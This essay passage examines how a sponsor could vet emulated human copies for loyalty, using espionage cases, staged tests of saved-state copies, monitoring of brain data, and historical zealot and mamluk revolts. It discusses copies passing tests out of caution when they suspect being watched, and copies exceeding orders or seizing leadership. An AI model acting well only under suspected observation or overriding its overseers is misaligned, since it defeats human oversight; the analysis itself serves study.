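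Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI agent, spied for Moscow over more than 20 years. The National Research Council judged that three polygraph tests during 15 years of his spying would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage, even if he had not tried to beat them.

A sponsor needs tests that fail for different reasons. A calm liar may beat a polygraph, but staying calm doesn't change bank records or what a former colleague remembers. Examiners should also reach their verdicts separately. The National Research Council points out that examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree more often, but their final decision will probably be less accurate. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different kinds of checks but found no serious study of how well a combination detects spies.

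Even a varied set of checks will miss a candidate who sincerely believes in the sponsor's cause today but abandons it in five years, because there is no disloyalty yet to detect.

### How Ana Montes kept her clearance

Security clearances are the closest thing governments have to vetting for loyalty. Ana Montes worked for the US Defense Intelligence Agency from 1985 and spied for Cuba until her arrest in September 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how the department vetted her.

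In those years an investigator interviewed the employee, checked records and spoke to supervisors and colleagues. The first investigation covered the previous 10 to 15 years, and investigators repeated it every five years for people with access to the most sensitive material. Managers also had to report signs of trouble each year, such as heavy drinking, drug use, debt, arrests, emotional problems or foreign contacts. Much of this is a search for weaknesses that an enemy could use to bribe or blackmail someone.

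Montes had few such weaknesses. She lived alone in a modest flat and told investigators she would have refused payment from the Cubans. Hanssen, by comparison, took more than $600,000, and Aldrich Ames, who spied on the CIA for Moscow, reportedly received up to $2.5 million. Montes acted out of anger at US policy in Latin America, especially its support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. An author interviewed by The World (2023) called her an ideological spy and said a like-minded fellow student had introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer.

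The FBI first investigated her in 1980, when she worked at the Department of Justice. People it interviewed described her as loyal and very moral. They may well have been right in 1980, because she became politically aware only during her graduate studies, which began in 1982, and the Cubans recruited her in late 1984. By the time she joined the DIA, she had already made a secret trip to Cuba. At the time, the DIA did not give applicants polygraph or psychological tests.

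The later checks turned up warnings. An official at her old department had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. When an investigator raised this in 1986, she professed her loyalty and said citizens had a right to criticise their government. In 1991 she admitted she had lied on her job application about something in her past. The reviewer noted that she tended to "twist the truth" and that her honesty was still a concern, but the lie was six years old and she kept her access. By 1994 she had also passed a polygraph.

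An employer has good reasons to overlook such things, since many loyal people dislike their government's foreign policy and many people have lied on an application. But a sponsor with a thousand other candidates could have dropped Montes in 1986 or 1991 and lost almost nothing. The reviewers had evidence against her but judged it by a standard designed to be fair to employees.

Other evidence was misleading. Her supervisors rated her excellent and the deputy director of central intelligence gave her an award, so a study of selection methods would have counted her as a success. The DoD Office of Inspector General also records that in 1992 she used privacy law to obtain her own security file, then photographed it for the Cubans. A rival that learns how a sponsor vets people can prepare the next candidate, and if that infiltrator were scanned, every copy would be an infiltrator too.

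One case can't show how often clearances fail, because nobody knows how many spies the same checks turned away or how many passed and were never caught. A counterintelligence official told the review, "We only really catch the dumb spies".

### Conduct that costs something

If answers are easy to fake and a good record at work proves little about loyalty, the best evidence before a scan is probably what candidates have given up for the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 percent of candidates are disloyal, and that 90 percent of loyal candidates and 80 percent of disloyal ones say they would die for the cause. Keeping only those who say it lowers the chance that a chosen candidate is disloyal from 1 percent to 0.89 percent. Suppose also that 20 percent of loyal candidates and 1 percent of disloyal ones once gave up a career for the cause. Keeping only those people lowers the chance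 to about 0.05 percent. The sponsor loses four-fifths of its loyal candidates, which it can accept if it has enough of them.

A sacrifice is good evidence of commitment only if it is large compared with what a pretender could hope to gain by making it. If the sponsor promises the chosen template's family 10 million dollars, and a pretender thinks some act will give him a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, the act is worth up to 10,000 dollars to him, so a donation of 5,000 dollars would prove very little. Sacrifices that candidates made before anyone announced a search are better evidence, since nobody could have made them to win the prize. A sacrifice repeated over many years is better still, because it also suggests that the commitment lasts.

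The research on hiring gives this some support. Life-history questionnaires had one of the highest validities in the table above and the most consistent results across settings. But their designers work out which facts about a person's past matter by comparing employees who did well with employees who did badly. A sponsor won't have the large group of known loyalists and known traitors it would need to do the same. It would have to judge which sacrifices count, then confirm with witnesses and documents that they happened.

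Sacrifice shows that someone is committed, but not what they are committed to. Montes spied without pay for more than 16 years, giving up a normal private life and risking prison while doing a demanding job well. When Nicaraguans voted in a new government in 1990 and her original reason for spying disappeared, she shifted her efforts to protecting Cuba. To Cuba, she would have looked like an excellent template, although she might have been a difficult one, since she decided for herself what to hand over and refused to gather secrets outside her own work.

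A rival could send someone equally devoted to it to volunteer for a scan, and that person might accept years of hardship to look convincing. Requiring large sacrifices would therefore deter an opportunist but not an infiltrator. To detect an infiltrator, the sponsor would have to check whether the candidate had seriously harmed the rival, such as by exposing its agents or wrecking one of its operations. Even then, a rival might think it worth losing a few agents to get its own person copied a million times.

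## Testing copies after the scan

Before the scan, a sponsor can study only the life a candidate has lived. Ana Montes's examiners couldn't go back to 1986 and ask her a different question. A sponsor with a saved state can do almost that. It can start a copy, offer it a bribe, note the answer and end the copy, then start another from the same state and offer twice as much. The second copy doesn't remember the first offer, so it has had no chance to prepare or take offence. If the sponsor changes only one detail between two runs and the copies behave differently, that detail is probably the cause.

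In 2010, Shulman proposed that a sponsor put copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, and observe the emulation software directly, until it had a clear picture of their loyalties. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described repeatedly restarting one person from the beginning to test them again, then giving them a very carefully limited role. She compared the result to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards could watch any inmate at any time, and said moral objections might prevent it.

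Finnveden and colleagues give the fullest account of such testing. Testers would have copies of one person hold thousands of conversations, each with a different partner. Some would take place in very stressful or very relaxing situations. In others, they would give the copy simulated drugs or alter its brain chemistry directly, and a few runs would last for years. Throughout, people or trained software would monitor the copy's brain activity for signs of emotion or lying. Finnveden and colleagues expect the conversations alone to give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. But nobody has tried any of these proposals, and they would help a sponsor judge its chosen template only if the emulation is a good copy of that person.

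### Is the copy still the person the sponsor chose?

Screening before the scan tests only the original person, and the emulation may differ. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warned that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered to perform better. A business or state that waited for faithful copies of people chosen for their loyalty and ethics could lose an enormous advantage to rivals that didn't wait. A sponsor might therefore choose a judge with a forty-year record and get an emulation that drafts rulings quickly but can't remember why she became a judge.

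Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model counts as an emulation. A model could have the right kinds of mechanism and still predict its original badly. They describe a model's behaviour on two scales, one running from no personality traits to a complete personality, the other from familiar situations to ones unlike anything in the data. A sponsor needs the top of both scales, because betrayal usually happens in unfamiliar situations. The field has no standard way to measure any of this. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses, the connections between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

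Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring fidelity at two levels, the network and the person. For the network, testers would measure how often neurons fire, the gaps between their spikes and how far groups of them synchronise. For the person, the emulation would take standard tests of planning, memory, language and attention, along with tests of its private memories and professional skills. The aim is to match the original's results, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. The tests could reveal particular faults. For example, the emulation may lose memories if the reconstruction misses some synapses, and neurons may fire together when they shouldn't if the simulation's time steps are too long. If the scan destroys the brain, the original must take all the personal tests beforehand.

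Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that becoming an emulation would itself change someone's personality, desires and goals. They therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, when most differences would come from the new hardware. The distinction is useful to a sponsor because a better reconstruction might restore devotion lost to missing synapses, but if a copy is no longer devoted because it no longer feels part of a country, the sponsor needs a different template.

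Most of these tests measure ability, and an emulation could match its original on every puzzle while caring less about land reform. The sponsor should therefore repeat the questions about commitment that it asked before the scan, and compare any changes with the person's normal inconsistency. Suppose the candidate answered 200 such questions twice, a month apart, and changed 20 answers. If the emulation gives 22 different answers, that is about as much as the candidate's own answers varied, but if it gives 60, it has probably changed.

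A sponsor that wants a million copies will also be tempted to simplify the emulation to reduce running costs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), which is about much coarser brain models, explains that a simplified model may reproduce a detailed simulation well and still fail to reproduce signals measured in real brains, because the detailed simulation rests on its own assumptions. The simplified copy therefore needs to match both the detailed emulation and the records of the living person.

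An emulation that fails these checks might still be loyal. But the sponsor could no longer rely on what it had learned about the original, and would have to base its confidence almost entirely on testing the copies.

### Staging the night of the election

In a staged situation, a copy faces what seems to be a real chance to be loyal or disloyal. It could help the sponsor to tell apart the four kinds of guard in the election example, whose records were equally spotless until the president ordered them to keep the winner out. With a saved state, the sponsor can run that night in advance:

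1. It starts a copy in a virtual guardhouse and lets it begin an ordinary shift.
2. News of the election arrives, followed by the president's order.
3. The sponsor records what the copy does, then ends it.
4. It starts another copy from the same state and changes one detail.

In one version, a court rules that the president may stay. In another, the winner promises to restore land reform, and in a third, the winner offers the clan more hardware. A guard who changes sides only after the court ruling is probably loyal to the law, while one who does so only for the hardware is probably loyal to the clan. If the copies believed the scenarios were real, the sponsor could learn in an afternoon what years of good service had not revealed.

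A sponsor could also test copies to measure how strong a loyalty is. Suppose a copy will accept any bribe above some amount and refuse anything lower. If the sponsor starts with a range from zero to a million dollars, makes each offer to a fresh copy, and halves the range each time, 20 copies are enough to find that amount to within a dollar. A living person would become suspicious long before the twentieth offer.

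Finnveden and colleagues would run more tests of high-stakes situations than of routine ones. A test might put the copy in a crisis where it plays a pivotal part, or have it notice suspicious behaviour that it should report. Because the more extreme tests take a lot of resources, the sponsor would begin with less demanding ones and go further only if the results or other evidence justified it. They also suggest that if all the copies need to absorb important news, a few should hear it first so that the testers can check that their goals haven't changed.

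The sponsor can also learn from a betrayal after it happens. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, and expects courts to use these copies to find out what somebody knew and intended. If a guard opened the gate to an enemy, the sponsor could restart it from earlier and earlier states, questioning each one until it found one that had not yet thought of doing so. It could then stage the events that followed that state for copies of its other templates.

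### What 10,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose copies of one template pass all 10,000 staged situations. If they would betray the sponsor in a share *p* of such situations, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is 3 in 10,000 here. Any higher rate of betrayal would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean record, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 a 95 percent upper bound.

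Even 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a betrayal rate of 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the sponsor wants to use the clan for far more decisions than it has tested. At 3 in 10,000, a million comparable decisions would include about 300 betrayals.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate of betrayal | Betrayals this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | About 30,000 |
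| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Running three million tests might be feasible. If each test takes an hour at human speed, 1,000 copies running at 100 times that speed would finish them in 30 hours. Making the tests independent is harder.

Engineers who test safety software have the same difficulty. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the example of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 tests without a failure would give 99 percent confidence that the system meets the target.

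Salako and Zhao then allow for failures that come in clusters. They use *x* for the overall rate of failure and *λ* for the chance that one failure is followed by another. The chance of *n* clean tests is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

If *λ* equals *x*, failures are independent, and the formula reduces to the simple one above. If *λ* is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − *x* however many tests there are. Between these extremes, a system that fails 1 percent of the time, with 99 percent of failures followed by another, has a 98 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If its failures were independent, the chance would be 37 percent.

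Test results from copies are likely to be strongly correlated. If the software contains no randomness, copies that start from the same state and face exactly the same situation will do the same thing, so running one test 10,000 times reveals no more than running it once. Varying the situations helps, but if one small team writes all 10,000, it may leave the same temptation out of every one. For example, if the copies would never take money but would all defect if the sponsor banned their religion, testing them with 10,000 different bribes would not reveal this.

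Failures will also cluster in real use, as in the earlier example of a thousand copies of one guard. If the clan's million decisions come from a million guards responding to the same broadcast, an average of 300 betrayals could mean a 3 in 10,000 chance that all of them defect at once.

Salako and Zhao also find that too many clean tests can undermine confidence. If an assessor thinks there is a small chance, such as 5 percent, that the results are positively correlated, then on the most cautious reading of the evidence, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as clean results accumulate. A very long run without a failure makes it more plausible that the tests are too easy, or that whoever checks the results is missing failures. The effect seems weaker if the assessor believes from the start that the system may have no faults at all, as a sponsor might believe of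 a truly devoted template. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that assuming independence sometimes makes little difference and sometimes makes a difference too large to ignore. It also finds that a system with no failures can inspire less confidence than one that has failed occasionally.

A sponsor could check its tests by running them on copies of people it knows to be open to bribery or loyal to something else, if such people agreed to a scan. If those copies also passed all 10,000 tests, passing would not show that a copy was loyal.

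### Situations that nobody can stage

The upper bound covers only decisions that resemble the tests. Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers can't feasibly produce some situations, such as those that unfold over a long time or are hard to create convincingly. The sponsor can infer little from a clean record about how a copy would behave in those situations.

For an ambassador who serves for 30 years, staging 10,000 careers would take 300,000 subjective years. The ambassador also needs colleagues, rivals and friends who can hold a conversation, and in practice these would have to be emulations too. With 50 of them in each career, the total passes 15 million years. Hanson expects intelligent background characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds. The sponsor could stage shorter or fewer careers, but 100 careers without a betrayal would still leave an upper bound of 3 in 100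 on the chance of betrayal per career.

Rare events are also difficult because, although a sponsor can stage a lost election or war, it can't stage a kind of crisis that nobody has thought of yet. It may most need the copies to be loyal in such a crisis. Finnveden and colleagues suggest placing copies under supervision whenever they meet something clearly unlike anything in their tests. That would suit a research team better than a gate guard, who may have to decide before a supervisor arrives.

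### When a copy suspects a test

Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. As a result, an emulation in an unusual situation will suspect it is being simulated and be especially loyal and reliable.

Testing is useful as a deterrent. Let *t* be the probability that the copy assigns to being in a test, and let *G* and *F* again be the gain from betrayal and the loss if the sponsor catches it. A copy that cares only about these consequences will betray the sponsor only if (1 − *t*) × *G* > *t* × *F*. If it thinks that nine out of ten such situations are tests, it will betray the sponsor only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. This deterrent works even if the sponsor never looks at the results.

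But the same suspicion makes the results less informative, because a disloyal copy may pass out of caution. Suppose 1 percent of templates are disloyal. If half of the disloyal ones would betray the sponsor in a convincing test, a pass lowers the chance that a template is disloyal from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If suspicion means that only 1 in 20 would do so, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.95 percent.

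Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful about making tests convincing. The testers would normally be at least as capable as the copy, so they should notice and be able to fix any flaw that would give a test away. A copy of the same template might be particularly good at this because it would know what would make it suspicious, but it might also share the disloyalty the sponsor is looking for. More realistic tests can't remove suspicion entirely, because a copy that knows its sponsor runs realistic tests has a reason to doubt any dramatic event. Testers can at most expect the copy to be unsure whether it is being tested, and Hanson argues that unsure copies behave well.

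The deterrent also has weaknesses. A short-lived copy again has little to lose unless it cares about its clan. Deterrence also fails if the copy becomes certain that an event is real rather than a test. A loyal copy may mistake a real attack for another exercise and fail to call for help.

### Reading motives from brain data

A guard copy may behave well in a test because it is loyal or because it is cautious, and its behavior alone doesn't show which. But the sponsor can record everything that happens in an emulation's simulated brain. If the sponsor could identify motives from that recording, it could tell the two kinds of guard apart.

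Nobody can yet read a copy's thoughts from its neural activity. Linssen and Koene note that researchers can't in general decode what a pattern of spikes means. A complete recording would show which neurons fired and when, but the sponsor would still have to work out whether the guard was thinking about treason.

To train software to detect lies, the sponsor would need recordings in which it knew whether the copy was lying. It could collect these easily by asking 1,000 copies to describe their childhood truthfully and another 1,000 to lie about it, then look for differences. The detector would be fitted to one brain, which avoids the differences between people that make other lie detectors less accurate. But lying about a childhood because an experimenter asks is very different from lying to protect a cause. The polygraph studies had the same weakness because they used mock crimes. The sponsor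 may have no recordings of this template being truly disloyal, which are the examples it needs most.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a copy that is sincere now but would change sides later. To catch it, the sponsor would have to read the dispositions behind its thoughts, but Finnveden and colleagues think that human values are probably spread over many habits and intuitions. For designed AI systems, they also consider changing a belief directly, so that a system believes nobody is testing it. If this worked on an emulation, it would remove much of the problem of copies suspecting a test, but the sponsor would first have to find where the brain holds that belief and change it without disturbing anything else.

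Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would presumably work best between copies of one template, because their brains are the most alike. The best reader of a suspect's mind would be a member of the same clan, who may share the suspect's motives or want to protect the suspect. A surface reading might also miss a grudge that the suspect wasn't thinking about.

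Detecting a change in a copy may be easier than reading its motives. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could watch selected parts of a mind for signs that its goals have shifted, without hearing the argument that shifted them. The sponsor could also compare a copy that had worked for a year with its earlier saved state, but would still need to learn how to distinguish a change of loyalty from ordinary learning, such as picking up a language.

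All of this would leave the copy with no private thoughts. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could get at an emulation's memories and mental states comparatively easily. Hanson's idea of a "safe" might limit the intrusion. Two short-lived copies enter the safe, and only a single yes or no comes out. A sponsor could adapt this by letting an examiner read the suspect's whole mind inside the safe, report only "loyal" or "disloyal", and then end. This would protect the suspect's secrets, but nobody could check the examiner's reasons.

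### Can a template consent for its copies?

If emulations are conscious, a staged bereavement causes real grief. Finnveden and colleagues have the same ethical worry about some of these tests as about resets.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) develop the objection through a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company secretly places her in virtual situations that set her values against humanity's interests. It lets her believe she has escaped, and puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. Before the company fully releases her, her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of further testing.

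Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma in ten ways, including by exploiting her labour and denying her a vote. A sponsor that tests copies thoroughly would find it hard to avoid at least four of these: destroying copies, making them suffer, deceiving them, and watching their thoughts without permission.

Bradley and Saad also reject several defences. The company can't plead self-defence, because it created the danger. It can't make up for the harm with pleasant experiences, because a good life for one copy does nothing for another copy that suffered and ended. Storing the copies would only postpone the decision about what finally happens to them. Bradley and Saad are also suspicious of appeals to the greater good, since people have often used them to justify harming outsiders. They leave open the possibility of ethical testing, but argue that anyone who attempts it has a great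 deal to justify.

Doubt about whether emulations are conscious weakens the objection less than one might expect. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1 percent, three million tests on separate copies would on average be equivalent to testing 30,000 people.

Bradley and Saad give four reasons why relying on consent would fail for Emma. Nobody could ask for her consent before the process that made her able to give it. She couldn't give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her. The company would have shaped her willingness to agree. And her mind changes so much that agreement at one stage might not last to the next.

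A template is in a better position than Emma because he is an adult who formed his values before the sponsor found him, and he can refuse before the scan. That deals with the problems of when to ask and, largely, of manufactured willingness, as long as the sponsor doesn't alter the emulation afterwards. He could also agree to deception in general terms, as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo without knowing it.

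It is less clear that his agreement covers his copies. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, he is deciding about his own future. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, notes that some supporters of emulation believe any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination is a death. On that view, the template signs for someone else, and the copy only remembers signing. People usually can't volunteer another adult for a dangerous experiment, however well they know them.

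Even if the agreement covers the copies, it may not last. A copy three months into a staged bereavement may want to stop, and volunteers in medical research are normally free to withdraw. But the sponsor would reveal the test by reminding the copy that it can leave, and without a reminder the copy can't use its right to withdraw, because it thinks its grief has a real cause.

A sponsor could reduce the problem but not solve it. It could start a fresh copy, describe the planned tests honestly, and ask whether they are acceptable. Other copies from the same state would probably give the same answer, but the sponsor would be predicting their consent, not getting it. The sponsor could also rely mainly on honest interviews and brief temptations, which hurt less than months of false grief and let it test many more kinds of situations. It would then know least about how copies behave under prolonged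 suffering.

The most devoted templates would probably agree to almost anything, and the sponsor would have chosen them partly for that reason. Bradley and Saad want stronger evidence of informed consent when a treatment harms someone mainly to benefit others, as when a person gives a kidney to a stranger. They also argue that it is wrong to create copies of Emma just to test her, even if the copies deeply want to be used that way, because a being that gives up its life for something trivial lacks self-respect. A sponsor could reply that preventing a coup is not trivial, but that defence is weaker for each additional test once millions have been run.

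## How committed copies could endanger their sponsor

A zealot can pass every test of sincerity and still turn on the sponsor, because the zealot is loyal to a cause rather than to the sponsor. If the sponsor signs a treaty, runs out of money, loses an election or dies, the copies may remain as devoted to the cause as the template was on the day of the scan, and may see the sponsor or its successor as an enemy of that cause.

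Suppose a government staffs its guard, land registry and rural police with copies of one lifelong campaigner for land reform. The government might depart from the cause by making a deal with the big landowners. It might cap estates at 500 hectares and believe it has served the cause, while the copies have always thought that reform meant abolishing estates. The copies might exceed their orders and evict landowners before the courts have ruled. Or, after watching three ministers mismanage the reform, the copies might conclude that they are its rightful leaders. The government would see only the deal with the landowners as a betrayal, so any of the other conflicts could surprise it.

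### Officials with a sacred policy

*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967), an economist's theory of how large organisations make decisions, divides officials into five types. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and convenience. The other three types mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, such as building nuclear submarines. Advocates are loyal to a broader set of functions or a whole organisation, such as a navy or a university. Statesmen are loyal to society as a whole.

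In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), a short early version of the theory, zealots seek power both for its own sake and to carry out their "sacred policies". Screening hard for low self-interest would remove the first motive but leave the second. A completely selfless copy committed to land reform, for example, may still want control of the ministry that carries it out.

Downs also expected officials to bend orders in favor of their own interests or sacred policies as they pass them down. Suppose an order passes through four officials, each of whom shifts it by one unit, which is too little for a supervisor to notice as disobedience. If each is equally likely to shift it in either direction, the order ends up 1.5 units from where it started on average, because some of the shifts cancel out. If all four are copies of one zealot, they all shift it the same way, and it ends up four units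 off.

Ordinary organisations also become less zealous as they grow. Campbell (2013) reports in *A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature* that Downs thought zealots or advocates dominate every new bureau, and that a fast-growing one loses its zeal as climbers join. A bureau that grows by copying keeps its zeal, since the ten-thousandth official is as zealous as the first. Downs offered these claims as hypotheses, with examples mostly from the United States, but the point about copying depends only on the copies being accurate.

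### When an organisation gains from biased staff

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that organisations should often hire people who do not share their preferences, so a cautious sponsor may have reason not to avoid everyone with strong views. In the model, an official decides whether a client gets something, such as a welfare payment or a visa. Finding out what the client deserves takes effort, and the employer can't see how much the official makes. Officials who care about clients work hard only if accurate decisions are good for clients.

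The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* derives the condition. In simplified notation, *D* is what deserving clients gain from getting the benefit, and *U* is what undeserving clients gain from a refusal, which is negative if they want the benefit anyway. The chance that somebody corrects a wrongful refusal is *r*, and the chance that somebody corrects a wrongful approval is *a*. Officials who sympathise with clients work harder if

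*D* × (1 − *r*) + *U* × (1 − *a*) > 0.

If the total is negative, officials who are hostile to clients work harder.

Nobody wants heart surgery they don't need, so *D* and *U* are both positive, and a hospital should hire sympathetic doctors. But guilty drivers want to escape a traffic fine as much as innocent ones do, so let *D* be 1 and *U* be −1. Innocent drivers complain about wrongful fines, while guilty drivers who escape a fine keep quiet, so suppose that *r* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1. The total is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the police should hire officers who are hostile to drivers.

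A guard's clients are the people at the gate. Intruders want to get in at least as much as invited guests do, and guests will complain if the guard turns them away. By Prendergast's reasoning, a suspicious zealot could therefore make a better guard than a fair-minded person. But the model assumes that the employer can always make the official hand over whatever she has found, and can overrule her. That assumption holds for a zealot who checks papers and then telephones an officer, but not for one with a rifle and permission to use it, because nobody can undo a shot once it is fired.

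Relying on volunteers can also be risky. In the model, if people care strongly about a policy and officials have some discretion, applicants tend to come from both extremes, while people in the middle don't care enough to accept the pay. A welfare office that wants sceptical officials may also attract people who want to pay every claimant. Offering more money can make this worse by attracting people who care only about the money. A public appeal for templates devoted to land reform might therefore attract its keenest supporters and a few allies of the landowners, and those allies would have the most to gain from having a thousand copies of themselves in the land registry.

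### Ibn Saud and the Ikhwan

Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, came to depend on zealots. In the 1910s, preachers of Wahhabism, a strict reform movement within Islam, began persuading the nomads of central Arabia to settle in farming villages and live as the preachers thought Muslims should. There were 52 of these villages by 1920 and 120 by 1929. The settlers, known as the Ikhwan or "brethren", fought ferociously for Ibn Saud and helped him conquer most of Arabia. He completed the conquest of the Hejaz, the region containing Mecca and Medina, in 1925.

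Ibn Saud now ruled holy cities that received pilgrims from the whole Muslim world, and Shiites whose practices he was willing to tolerate. He had also agreed borders with neighbouring states under British protection. The Ikhwan wanted to force conversions, ban tobacco and worship at shrines, and continue the holy war across those borders. When their leaders met in 1926, they condemned Ibn Saud for letting one son travel to England and another to Egypt, for collecting unlawful taxes, and for bringing in cars, telephones and the telegraph.

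Ibn Saud put the complaints to the religious scholars. In January 1927 the scholars agreed with several complaints and held that some of the taxes were unlawful, but they denied the Ikhwan any right to disobey. They also affirmed that only the ruler could declare a holy war. That November about 100 tribesmen attacked a police post in Iraq and killed six policemen, although Ibn Saud had forbidden raids. British aircraft bombed his territory in response. In March 1929 his army of about 30,000 met 8,000 to 10,000 of the rebels at Sabilla and defeated them with machine guns. The main body of survivors surrendered to the British in January 1930.

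The Ikhwan quarreled with a ruler who compromised, while they read the faith more strictly than he did and raided beyond his orders. It's unclear how much of this was due to belief, because they came from tribes that had long lived partly by raiding, and fixed borders threatened that living as well as the holy war. A single rebellion also can't show how often zealots rebel.

The defeat of the Ikhwan revolt is the part of this history that applies least well to copies. Only a minority of the Ikhwan rebelled. Many others shared their complaints but stayed at home, and some of them later served in what became the Saudi National Guard. Ibn Saud could defeat the rebels because the Ikhwan were thousands of different people. If they had all been copies of Faisal al-Duwaish, a rebel leader, he might have faced all of them at the Battle of Sabilla.

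Resetting copies could make their strict reading of a doctrine harder to soften. Al Fahad (2004), writing in the *New York University Law Review*, describes an earlier Saudi ruler who asked the Ottoman governor of Iraq for military help and found a scholar to approve the request. Most scholars rejected the ruling, and at least one declared its author an apostate, which amounted to a death sentence. In 1990 the kingdom's leading clerics approved the presence of American troops, who were not even Muslims. The religious establishment had spent a century getting used to its rulers' compromises, which copies reset every morning to a nineteenth-century saved state would never have done.

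### Believers who lose patience

Most disappointed believers don't start a war. In *Why they leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) studied 87 autobiographies by former members of terrorist groups. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the experiences most closely linked to a decision to leave were burnout and disillusionment with the group's strategy, leaders, other members or daily work. Loss of faith in the ideology played a part in only 29 percent of decisions, and fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least cited reasons.

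If copies behaved the same way, a sponsor could lose their support while they still believed in the cause it recruited them for, and threats would do little to win it back. The evidence is thin, though. People who publish their memoirs are an unusual group, and members of a terrorist cell live very differently from guards or clerks. A study of two other groups, also summarised by Peace Science Digest, found that commitment to the ideology and loyalty to the leaders kept members in place even when they had complaints about operations. Both findings make sense if believers forgive mistakes as long as they trust their leaders, but a sponsor that made a deal with the cause's enemies would lose that trust.

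Unlike members of such groups, a copy running on the sponsor's hardware can't leave, which is another reason to offer it a safe retirement.

### Soldiers who outlived their master

A sponsor could avoid arguments about doctrine by choosing copies that are loyal to a person. Medieval Muslim rulers tried to produce soldiers with this kind of loyalty by buying boys from outside the Muslim world and training them for war. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no local family to favour and owed their whole careers to their master. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt in the 1240s, built a large regiment of them.

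Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was in Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed his death, and his mamluks helped to defeat the crusaders. Then his son Turanshah arrived from a distant part of the family's lands and began giving important posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed Turanshah in May 1250. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler, and she soon married Aybak, a mamluk commander who became sultan.

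The regiment had served al-Salih well while he lived, but its loyalty didn't pass to an heir who threatened its position. The new rulers were no safer. LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate* recounts that Shajar al-Durr had Aybak strangled in 1257, partly because she feared an alliance he might make by remarrying. Aybak's fifteen-year-old son reigned for two years before Qutuz, a leading mamluk, deposed him. Qutuz thought the country needed a strong ruler to face the Mongols. His army beat them in 1260, and UEN Pressbooks relates that another mamluk, Baybars, murdered him days later and took the throne.

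Qutuz may well have been right about the boy. A copy could reach the same conclusion about its sponsor's successor without being greedy, and might have good evidence for it. A more competent copy would find its own claim to lead more convincing. For example, a general who ran at 100 times human speed throughout a president's four-year term would gain 400 years of experience, and would then have to take orders from somebody new to the job.

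In other ways the mamluks are a poor guide to selfless copies. They had careers, property and rivals, so rulers could bargain with them. Baybars ended one revolt by offering the rebel commander gifts and a pardon, then made him a close confidant. A zealous copy would probably refuse the gifts, and a guard copy that exists for only one shift has no career for a ruler like Turanshah to threaten. The case best fits long-running copies with their own ambitions. It also suggests that a sponsor should test any copies loyal to a person by staging the sponsor's own death and seeing whom they obey next.

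Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but Christian kings later lasted increasingly long compared with Muslim sultans. They attribute this partly to how rulers raised armies. European kings recruited through landed nobles, who gained the power to constrain them, and those constraints were associated with greater stability. Sultans who had mamluks didn't need their local notables, so the notables had less bargaining power.

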